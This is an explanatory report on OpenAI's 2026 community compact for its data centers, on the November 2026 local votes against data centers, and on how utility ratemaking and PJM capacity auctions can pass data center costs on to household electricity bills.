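# OpenAI's National Community Compact and the cost of powering AI data centers

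## What did OpenAI announce, and who normally pays for a data center's power?

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published two documents about the data centers it builds in the United States. The National Community Compact lists OpenAI's promises to the places that will host its future sites. The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint lists rules that OpenAI wants Congress, the states and local governments to adopt. The two overlap a good deal, especially on electricity costs, but the compact is a voluntary commitment by OpenAI alone, while the blueprint's rules would apply to every large developer if lawmakers or regulators adopted them. OpenAI introduced both documents in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, where it argued that voluntary commitments need public rules behind them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at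 future US computing campuses* (2026).

In the compact, OpenAI promises to pay for the electricity its future sites use and for the infrastructure that serves them, and to post financial assurances in case a project is delayed, reduced or canceled. It will write a water plan for each site, prefer cooling systems that use little water, and commission independent noise studies. It will not require public officials to sign secrecy agreements, with narrow exceptions. It will publish the number of jobs it expects at each site, work with unions and training providers, and fund priorities chosen with residents. Each site will get its own local compact, a named contact and an annual progress report. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI also promises to cut the sites' power draw when demand on the grid is unusually high.

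The announcement came two days after voters in 10 states sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, linked the announcement to the vote, writing that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action" (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them 'compute campuses'*). OpenAI also says it was working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). That is plausible for the electricity promise, at least, since OpenAI had made a version of it in January.

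OpenAI now calls large AI data centers "compute campuses." It justifies the name by saying that these sites need specialized equipment and regular hardware upgrades, which keep skilled workers and local suppliers busy long after construction ends. Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, was not persuaded. He told Sataua that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse."

### What an AI data center does with electricity

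A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. In an AI data center, most of those computers are racks of graphics processors, chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. OpenAI uses them to train and run its models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its predictions improve, and it keeps many thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

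AI data centers need so much power because they contain many chips, packed tightly together. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). These systems usually come in racks of 72 processors. Each rack is about the size of a large refrigerator and draws around 120 kilowatts, compared with perhaps ten for a rack of ordinary servers. Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, so the building needs pumps, fans and often chillers, which use more electricity. The chips are also very expensive, so their owners want to keep them running day and night.

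An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts. One of those racks therefore draws as much power as a hundred homes. A megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) meets the average demand of roughly 800 homes. A gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and meets the average demand of about 800,000 homes. But on a hot afternoon, when everyone's air conditioner is running, a megawatt covers only a few hundred homes.

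OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a policy paper on energy, more modestly describes a gigawatt as roughly enough for "a small American city." It puts total US generating capacity at 1,251 gigawatts. Across some 340 million people, that is one gigawatt for about every 270,000, which is the population of a small city. But much of that capacity is held for the hottest and coldest days and sits idle for much of the year, whereas a data center runs around the clock. The comparison with average household use is therefore probably a better guide to how much electricity a site will consume.

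Data centers of all kinds used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected a share of 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to Department of Energy figures cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, published three days before the compact, cites a projection that US data center capacity will pass 100 gigawatts by 2030. That would equal about 8% of the generating capacity given in OpenAI's paper.

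### How a regulated utility recovers its spending

Somebody has to build the power plants, high-voltage lines and substations that such customers need. In much of the United States that is a regulated utility: a private company with a monopoly over an area, a duty to serve the customers in it, and prices that a state commission must approve. Georgia Power, which will supply OpenAI's planned site in Effingham County, Georgia, is one. (Many towns and rural areas have a city-owned or cooperative utility instead, and there a local board or council usually sets the rates.)

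The utility spends first and collects later. It plans a new plant or line, and for large projects it often needs the commission's permission before it starts. Once the equipment is running, or sometimes earlier, the utility opens a rate case, a proceeding much like a trial, in which it sets out its costs and asks for new rates. The commission's staff, consumer advocates and large industrial customers can all contest the figures. If the commission finds that some of the spending was imprudent it can disallow it, and the shareholders take the loss. What survives goes into a total called the revenue requirement:

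revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

The rate base is the value of the utility's equipment that customers have not yet paid off. The allowed return covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. Fuel is an operating cost, and utilities generally charge customers for it without a markup.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation and lines that will last 40 years, and the commission allows a return of 7%. In the first year, customers owe $2.5 million in depreciation and $7 million in return, a total of $9.5 million before taxes and upkeep. The return shrinks each year as customers pay off the equipment. Over 40 years, these payments total about $244 million. The utility also has a reason to welcome big new customers, because its profit grows with the amount it builds.

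The commission then divides the revenue requirement among classes of customers, typically residential, commercial and industrial. Each class should pay the costs it causes. The commission therefore allocates metering and billing costs by the number of customers in each class, and fuel costs by the energy they use. It allocates the cost of plants and major lines mostly by each class's share of demand at the busiest hours, because that demand determines how much the utility has to build. If households account for 40% of that peak in the example above, their share of the first year's $9.5 million is $3.8 million, or $3.80 for each of a million homes.

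Dividing these costs among customer classes requires judgment. Changing which hours count as the peak, or using one hour instead of an average of several, can shift large sums from one class to another, and the parties to a rate case argue over these choices at length.

Apart from its size, a data center is a customer like any other. It pays a rate, usually with one charge for the energy it uses and another for its highest demand. It will often pay directly for equipment that serves nobody else, such as the line from the nearest substation. All customers normally share the cost of power plants and the main transmission network, in proportions that a commission sets, even when one customer's arrival was the reason for building them. The data center's payments go toward these shared costs, so other people's bills can rise or fall depending on whether its payments cover the costs it adds. A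 promise to pay the full cost departs from this arrangement, and carrying it out requires somebody to decide which parts of a shared grid exist because of one customer.

### States with competitive power markets

More than a dozen states, including Ohio, Texas, Pennsylvania and Illinois, have separated power generation from delivery. In these states, the local utility still owns the poles and substations, has a monopoly over them, and recovers their cost through rates that a commission approves. Federal regulators oversee the rates for most of the long-distance transmission network, though Texas, whose main grid is largely separate from its neighbors', regulates its own. But independent companies own most of the power plants there, and no commission guarantees them a return.

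These companies sell their output in a wholesale market run by a grid operator. Each plant offers electricity at a price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. All the accepted plants then receive the price of the most expensive offer accepted. If three plants offer power at $20, $35 and $60 per megawatt-hour and the region needs all three, each earns $60 per megawatt-hour. Households buy this power through a retail supplier of their choice, or through a default service that the utility arranges for those who don't choose one.

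PJM, the grid operator for Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, also holds capacity auctions, in which it pays plant owners to promise that their plants will be available when demand peaks. Suppliers pass that cost on to their customers. Texas has no such auction and relies on very high prices during shortages to attract new plants.

The two systems place the risk of overbuilding on different parties. When a regulated utility builds an unnecessary plant, its customers may keep paying for it for decades, provided the commission approved the spending. In a competitive market, the plant's owner loses the money. But customers there are more exposed to price increases, because old and new buyers pay the same market price, and one very large new buyer can raise it for everyone in the region. That makes "full cost" harder to define in Ohio than in Georgia. A commission can order a data center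 to pay for a substation, but it has no comparable way to charge it for an increase in the market price.

### OpenAI's building plans

OpenAI says it wants so many sites because computing power limits everything else it does. In April 2026, it argued that more computing allows better models, which attract more use, and that the revenue from that use pays for more computing. It also says that added capacity lowers the cost of delivering AI. These arguments serve OpenAI's interest in building, but the pace of its contracting suggests that it believes them.

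OpenAI calls this building effort Stargate. When the company announced it in January 2025, the goal was to secure 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had exceeded that goal, having added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, and was looking at more sites across the country. The secured total includes capacity that OpenAI has contracted for but its partners have not yet built.

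The April total is already out of date, because in August OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. That figure counts only the computing equipment, so the site will draw more once cooling is included. Eight gigawatts is the average use of 6.4 million homes, more than the roughly five million households in Ohio. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, largely over existing lines. The rest depends on new power plants, transmission lines, permits and financing, and construction will run through 2032. The Georgia campus would have a capacity of 3.2 gigawatts, according to Data Centre Magazine's project profile, *OpenAI*. That is the average use of about 2.6 million homes.

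Much of OpenAI's computing takes place in buildings owned by other companies. The Abilene site runs on Oracle's cloud service. OpenAI's January 2026 plan, *Stargate Community*, lists a campus with Microsoft in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The developer Related Digital is building in Saline, Michigan, for Oracle and OpenAI. Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil 5 New Stargate AI Data Center Sites* values the Oracle partnership at more than $300 billion over five years and describes computing capacity from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. OpenAI calls the approach "partner-centric" and says that no company could build on this scale alone.

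The compact covers only future sites that OpenAI both owns and operates. The Ohio project, the largest of those described above, does not meet that condition. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Under the terms OpenAI published in August, SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines.

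## What did voters decide about data centers on November 3, 2026?

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of the 41 local contests about them on November 3, 2026, according to Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for large projects.

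| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban most data centers, or only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Introduce zoning in unincorporated areas | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
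| Require financial guarantees | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Express opposition (non-binding) | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Express support (non-binding) | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezone land from residential to industrial | 4 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Allow data centers in a particular area | 1 | Nevada | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
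| Require extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Ballotpedia scored each measure by its effect, so a majority against rezoning land for a data center counts the same as a majority for a ban. Other trackers used slightly different criteria for which measures to include. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, included any question directly about data centers, as well as voter-approval rules that campaigners wrote to stop one (*Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). It counted 45 measures, according to Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026). Redbud also found that Harwood was the only place where the vote favored data centers.

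### Four local votes

Voters in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, approved restrictions rather than a ban. Under Issue 28, a developer needs the approval of the city's voters for any project that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or use over 500,000 gallons of water a day. The measure also sets enforceable standards for a project's impact on the community. Twenty megawatts is the average use of about 16,000 homes, but it would power only about 165 of the AI racks described earlier, with nothing left for cooling. Almost any new AI data center would therefore need voters' approval.

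The campaign was aimed at a campus of at least six server buildings that the developer Headwaters wants to build. In *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development*, Geniusz (2026) reports that opponents argued the rule could also hold back growth unrelated to data centers. They have a point, since a large warehouse or housing development could cross the 50-acre threshold while using little power.

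Perry, Ohio, still allows data centers, but its Issue 16 requires developers of very large ones to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Of the 41 measures, this one comes closest to the financial assurances in OpenAI's compact. But Perry's guarantees protect the community, while OpenAI's assurances are meant to protect other electricity customers. Developers can also avoid Perry's requirement by forgoing the tax incentives.

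Four of the 41 measures concerned a single proposal in Wilmington, Ohio. The city had rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial for a $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters rejected all four rezonings.

Voters in Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, rejected a charter amendment by 325 to 105 (76% to 24%). The amendment would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project of any kind. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that it would not have affected the data center that the developer Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment because of what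 the reviews would cost a small city, and he disputed that the result was a simple referendum on data centers.

Supporters of the amendment don't see its defeat as an endorsement of data centers either. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for it, told Rogelberg that residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. Hankey and the mayor of Fargo had already signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer by then. Supporters also say that a campaign against the amendment played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). A resident who disliked data centers could still have voted no to spare the city the expense, so headlines about a town that voted "in favor of data centers" overstate the result.

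### How much the count shows

Nine of the 41 measures, in Illinois, New Jersey and Ohio, were non-binding, so officials don't have to act on the results. Excluding them barely changes the overall result, because voters favored limits in 31 of the other 32.

The concentration of measures in Ohio is a bigger qualification. The state has fewer than 4% of the country's people but held 21 of the 41 measures. It has the fourth most operating data centers of any state, according to Power Clean Future Ohio's *Ohio Communities Rebuke Data Centers on Election Day*, and its constitution lets residents of any municipality put local laws to a vote. Some of the projects that Ohio voters opposed were for Amazon and Meta, according to Law360's *Ohio Voters Limit Data Centers In Ballot Question Test*. Virginia and Texas, the two states with the most operating data centers, had no measures in the count, and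 neither did Georgia.

Measures also tend to appear where opponents have already organized. More than half of those on the November ballots began as citizen initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). An initiative requires residents to draft a petition and collect signatures, which they seldom do in a town that is content with its data center. But some towns with plenty of opposition never got a vote. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives.

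The movement also grew quickly. In early April, Ballotpedia knew of only five local measures for 2026. Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first of these votes that month, and 66% of voters supported requiring public approval for large tax increment districts, which use future property-tax growth to pay for development. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). By mid-November, voters had decided 47 measures, and 46 of the results favored limits, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026). Failures at the state level contributed to the growth. MultiState, a government-relations firm, links the turn to local ballots to Maine Governor Janet Mills's veto of a statewide moratorium.

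An Ohio group wants to go further and amend the state constitution to ban data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. It needed 413,487 valid signatures to qualify for the 2026 ballot and is now aiming for 2027. Kasler (2026) explains in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that the group will now need more signatures, because Ohio requires a tenth of the votes cast in the last race for governor and turnout in November was a record.

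### What polls add, and why people object

Polls reach people whose towns held no vote, so they help show how unusual the voting towns were. In the November contests, 77% of voters sided against data centers, according to Mahoney. In August, the University of Texas and the Texas Politics Project asked 1,200 registered voters in Texas about a data center in their own community. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that 57% were opposed, 30% were in favor and 14% didn't know. Among those with an opinion, about two-thirds were opposed. The contests and the poll put different questions to voters in different places, but one would expect more opposition in the contests if measures appear where opposition is strongest. Opponents were still a clear majority in Texas, where no town in the count voted.

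National figures are consistent with this. Power a Clean Future Ohio, which campaigns for clean energy, cites a finding that 70% of Americans oppose data centers in their local communities. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44% said they would welcome one nearby. At most 56% could have been opposed then, so opposition would have risen by at least 14 percentage points, though differences in wording could account for some of that.

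In the Texas poll, 41% of respondents were strongly opposed and only 10% strongly in favor. This imbalance matters a lot in local politics, where a few dozen committed people can fill a council meeting or a petition.

Concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control were behind the November votes, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door. Texas residents worry about scarce water as well as electricity demand, according to *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (Walden, 2026).

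None of the 27 successful measures set an electricity rate, which is usually up to a state commission. Towns do control land use, so people who are angry about their bills may vote for a ban because it is the option they have. That makes it hard to tell how many of these voters OpenAI's electricity promise would satisfy. The promise would not get a project past any of the 17 full and partial bans, which contain no general exemption for developers that pay their own costs.

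### The December votes

The industry did better in Clarksville, Arkansas, on December 1, when voters allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that the developer Serverfarm is already building, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). In this kind of deal, the city typically holds title to the property and leases it to the company, whose rent repays the bondholders. The company usually saves on property tax and makes agreed payments to the city instead. Residents had forced the vote by submitting 425 signatures against each of two ordinances, but it decided only the financing, not whether Serverfarm could build.

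In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had started before the vote, and voters had no direct way to stop it on the ballot. People who can no longer prevent a data center have more reason to think about the revenue it will bring, but two towns are too few to establish a pattern.

Two more towns will vote this month. Hollis, Maine, decides on December 8 whether to pause new and expanded data centers for 180 days. The day after the November election, its select board lowered the pause's size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500. On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. Residents proposed the ban in response to a project planned by Stark Power.

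### The governors' races

Democrats who had promised to halt new permits for data centers and tighten the rules on building them won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI launches campaign to win public support for data centers* (Mullick, 2026). OpenAI has a current or planned site in each state. Shares in data center operators and power companies fell the day after the election.

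The Texas winner, Gina Hinojosa, made the most detailed promises. She wants no new permits for data centers until the legislature passes a set of protections. Developers would have to hire union labor, give up nondisclosure agreements, and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, "including the hidden costs." The state would end its subsidies, and a data center's water contract would become unenforceable if it threatened a community's supply. Several of these demands resemble promises in OpenAI's compact. The main difference is that Hinojosa would require developers to prove they won't raise household bills before they could build.

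Her Republican opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had moved a long way in the same direction. In 2015 he signed a 20-year sales tax exemption for large data centers, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." By June 2026 he wanted to repeal the exemption and keep AI data centers out of rural neighborhoods. In August he paused approvals to power up new large data centers and asked for an audit of every one seeking a grid connection. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency not to issue them permits until the state finished its reviews.

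Hinojosa predicted that Abbott would lift the pause as soon as the election was over. His office notified the agency on November 13 that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. Developers therefore have about two months to obtain permits before Hinojosa takes office in January.

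Hinojosa has called for a moratorium until the legislature meets in January to pass what she calls "real protections," according to Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*. How long it would last depends on lawmakers. Democrats won the Texas House, but Republicans still hold the state Senate. If the Senate refuses to act, Hinojosa will have to choose between a much longer pause and ending it without the protections she wants. The environmental agency's commissioners also serve staggered terms, so she will start with Abbott's appointees.

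A long Texas moratorium could affect OpenAI through its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave. Bickerton reports that analysts at Baird, an investment firm, named both among the companies that could lose business.

The incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio also take office in January, so neither has yet been able to order a pause. Their powers over electricity will differ because Ohio's governor appoints the state's utility commissioners, while Georgia's voters elect theirs. Georgia's governor can therefore press for stricter rules but cannot choose the people who set Georgia Power's rates.

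Data centers were probably not the main reason for these victories. Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5, with some races still undecided, and a swing of that size would have helped their candidates for governor whatever they said about data centers. In Texas, both candidates had come out against unrestricted building by the fall, so voters who wanted more data centers had nobody to vote for. Bickerton also cites a *Newsweek* analysis in which members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. The swing toward Democrats could explain that too, if more of the supporters were Republicans.

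### Was the compact a response to the vote?

Two days after the election, Lehane presented the compact as an answer to the voters. But according to Mullick, OpenAI told reporters that it had been developing the policies since August, so the November 3 results can't have prompted the work.

Some independent evidence supports the earlier date. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, described the new name on November 2, the day before the vote. This shows that the public-relations side of the plan was under way, though it is weaker evidence about the commitments themselves. Two days would also have been very little time to write a set of national promises and a policy blueprint and have lawyers check them.

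Voters could still have influenced the compact, even with an August start. By the middle of that month, residents had decided four local measures on data centers, all in favor of limits, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Abbott had turned against the tax exemption he signed, and Hinojosa was calling for a moratorium. On July 30, protesters had rallied against the OpenAI and Oracle site in Saline, Michigan. OpenAI had good reason to expect opposition in November. It most likely wrote the compact in response to the opposition building over the summer, and timed or framed the release to suit the election. The public evidence does not show whether the election results changed any of the terms.

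OpenAI's executives described the problem differently that week. On November 4 its president, Greg Brockman, said the industry needed to better explain to communities "why data centers can be beneficial to them," which suggests that people object because they haven't heard the case for data centers. The next day, Sataua reports, Lehane acknowledged that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities' loss of control over their future. Better explanations won't do much to ease those worries if bills keep rising.

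## How can a data center raise other people's electricity bills?

A new data center can raise other customers' bills if they share the cost of equipment the utility builds for it, if its demand raises market prices, or if it closes early and leaves costs unpaid. Its payments also help cover the grid's existing costs, which pushes other customers' bills down. The usual rules for who pays depend on the kind of cost, and some costs are much easier than others to trace to one customer.

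### Equipment that serves only the site

The easiest costs to trace are those of the site's own substation and the line that connects it to the grid. Neither would exist without the data center, which usually pays for them directly.

Utilities can pass the cost of connecting a data center on to all their customers. A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts often connects directly to the high-voltage network, and the utility may class the new equipment as part of the transmission system, whose costs all customers share. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, looked for such cases in seven states served by PJM and found $4.3 billion in data center connection costs in 2024 that utilities were passing on to customers in general (Jacobs, 2025, *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts*). These costs are easy to trace to particular data centers.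 Other customers pay them because of how the rules classify the equipment, so regulators could change who pays without solving a hard accounting problem.

### Shared transmission lines

Power lines farther from the data center serve many customers. Those customers normally share the cost of the lines in proportion to their peak demand, including the cost of upgrades needed because of one new customer.

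Engineers can estimate how much one group of customers adds to the cost of the network by modeling it with and without them. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, did this for 371 data center projects in Texas with a combined capacity of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, about 8 gigawatts of which is already running. They added the data centers to a synthetic network that resembles the Texas grid and counted the lines and transformers that would overload if any other one failed. Fixing them would cost $32.4 billion up front, or $2.7 billion a year.

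The data centers caused all of that spending in the model, but under the main allocation rule they would pay only about $0.8 billion of the annual cost, or 30%, and everyone else would pay the rest. Texas bases transmission charges on demand during four summer peaks, so a large customer can avoid much of the charge by cutting its use then, even though it relies on the lines for the rest of the year. When Zhou and colleagues left data centers out of the peak calculation, the charge to a typical household rose from 0.52 to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

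Tracing the cost to a single site is harder than tracing it to data centers as a group. If a line has room for one new data center and two arrive, the upgrade could be attributed to either one. The cost also depends on location. In the same study, serving 5 gigawatts of new demand required $137 million a year of investment at Austin and $252 million at Childress, which is in a part of Texas with weaker connections to the rest of the grid.

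### New power plants

Where utilities own the power plants, customers share the cost of new ones in the same way. The traditional justification is that everyone benefits from a larger, more reliable system. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that this no longer holds when a utility builds for a handful of very large customers. It explains how utilities can compete for technology companies by offering them discounts and recovering the difference from everyone else.

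A utility that wants the extra profit from building infrastructure may sign a special contract with a data center at a price below the ordinary rate and keep some of the terms confidential. Households can't switch to another utility. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, Martin and Peskoe also blame the "subjectivity and complexity of ratemaking," which they say makes it hard for outsiders to notice when one group of customers is subsidizing another. Their analysis shows how the rules permit such a subsidy but doesn't estimate how much households have paid.

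A power plant can only partly be traced to one customer. A utility might order 1,000 megawatts of new generation soon after a 1,000-megawatt data center signs up, but it may also be replacing an old coal plant or preparing for growth elsewhere. Once the new plant is running, it also supplies all the other customers.

### An illustrative utility

A new customer raises other people's bills if it adds more to the utility's costs than it pays, and lowers them if it adds less. Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 4,000 megawatts and fixed costs of $800 million a year for its plants, lines and substations. To cover these costs, it charges $200 a year for every kilowatt of peak demand, so a home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak pays $600 a year. Then a 1,000-megawatt data center joins and pays the same rate as everyone else.

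| Fixed costs the data center adds | New total | Average per kilowatt | Bill for a 3-kilowatt home |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year | $900 million | $180 | $540 |
| $200 million a year | $1,000 million | $200 | $600 |
| $300 million a year | $1,100 million | $220 | $660 |

The break-even cost of serving the data center is $200 million, because it adds a million kilowatts and the old average cost was $200 per kilowatt. A utility with spare capacity in its plants and lines may well spend less than that, while one that has to build everything new may spend more. Data centers can therefore lower or raise other customers' bills, even at the same utility. The first data center might use up the spare capacity, and the second might need a new power plant.

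In the $300 million case, the data center pays $220 million and other customers cover the remaining $80 million of the costs it caused. In the $100 million case, it pays $180 million, and the extra $80 million reduces other customers' bills. If the commission instead charged the data center exactly the costs it added, other customers would pay $200 per kilowatt in both cases. A promise to pay the full added cost therefore protects other customers from an increase when the data center is expensive to serve, but they lose the saving when it is cheap to serve.

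Giving a data center a discount can turn a good deal for households into a bad one. In the $100 million case, suppose the utility had attracted the data center by charging it only $90 per kilowatt. The data center would pay $90 million, other customers would have to pay $810 million, and their rate would rise to $202.50 per kilowatt.

### Stranded costs

The savings in the example also depend on the data center staying. Suppose it adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, lowers the average to $180, and closes after a few years. The utility still has to recover $900 million a year, but now from customers using the original 4,000 megawatts. The average rises to $225, higher than before the data center arrived. If the data center stays but uses only half the power it asked for, the average is $200 and the saving disappears.

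These are worst cases, because the utility might find another customer for the equipment or sell the surplus power. The commission could also decide that the spending was imprudent and make shareholders pay some of it. Otherwise the remaining customers pay. The cost is easy to trace to the customer responsible, but by then that customer may no longer owe the utility anything. Regulators therefore try to secure long contracts, minimum bills and guarantees before the utility starts building.

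### Capacity prices

In a competitive market, a data center can pay every charge it owes and still make power more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a region buys 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, and a new 1,000-megawatt customer pushes the price up to $120. (These figures are also invented.) The new customer pays about $44 million a year for its own capacity. Everyone else pays $730 million a year more than before, and most of that increase goes to the owners of existing plants.

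The only way to estimate that $730 million is to calculate what the auction price would have been without the new customer, because the amount doesn't correspond to any piece of equipment. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, makes this calculation for data centers as a group.

| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Total auction cost | Part due to data centers |
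|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The price for 2024/25 had been $28.92, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive in July that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%, over the four later auctions.

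A price cap held down the total cost in at least two of the auctions, so the falling percentages don't show that the problem is going away. Without the cap, the 2026/27 auction would have cost $19.3 billion instead of $16.1 billion, and data centers would have accounted for more of the cost.

These percentages are also easy to misread. The $6.5 billion for 2027/28 is 40% of the auction's total cost, and a 65.5% increase over what the auction would have cost without data centers. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026) describes the 63% for 2025/26 as a share of the price increase, but the $9.3 billion is 63% of the total cost.

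Most of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet, because PJM holds its auctions ahead of time and buys enough capacity to meet forecast demand. Of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that hadn't been built but could be running by then, according to Utility Dive. PJM's forecast of peak demand for that year was 5,250 megawatts higher than its forecast for the year before, and data centers made up nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase (PJM, 2025). If some of those projects are late or never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. This is similar to a stranded cost, except that it is included in a market price and no utility has to account for it.

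The monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates raised this objection in November. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that they asked PJM to postpone the auction it planned for December until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor has long wanted data centers to bring their own new generation, which it says would limit or eliminate the effect of their uncertain demand on other customers.

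There is little sign so far that high prices are attracting the new plants that would bring prices back down. In the auction for 2028/29, forecast peak demand rose by about 2,000 megawatts, but the auction secured only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, Power Magazine reports. A power plant takes six or seven years to build and a data center two or three, according to Garimella. Investors also hesitate to build when they can't tell how much of the forecast demand will appear.

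### From the auction to a household bill

A home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak needs about 3 kilowatts of capacity, which costs less than $3 a month at the 2024/25 price and about $25 at the 2025/26 price. This rough calculation fits the increase in New Jersey, where residential bills rose by 17% to 20% on June 1, 2025, when the new capacity price took effect. New Jersey residents were paying for growth elsewhere in the region, since their state has only 50 operating data centers in Garimella's count, compared with 552 in Virginia, and most of the 50 are older facilities built for finance and telecom companies.

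*Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026) describes the same problem in Illinois, where customers of the state's two largest utilities now pay 29% to 50% more for the supply part of their bills than two years ago, mainly because of capacity auctions. The Citizens Utility Board, the consumer group that published the article, warns that blocking a nearby data center won't protect anyone's bill. People who voted for a local ban in November to keep their electricity affordable are likely to be disappointed, at least in the PJM states, because a ban in Grove City doesn't affect demand in Virginia.

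The auction totals overstate what customers paid. Some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price, which is why PJM says that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers. Capacity also made up only 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, compared with 60% for energy and 22% for transmission, according to Utility Dive. That helps explain why the monitor attributed only 9% of all wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Wholesale costs for that period totaled $56.7 billion, so the data centers' share was about $5 billion.

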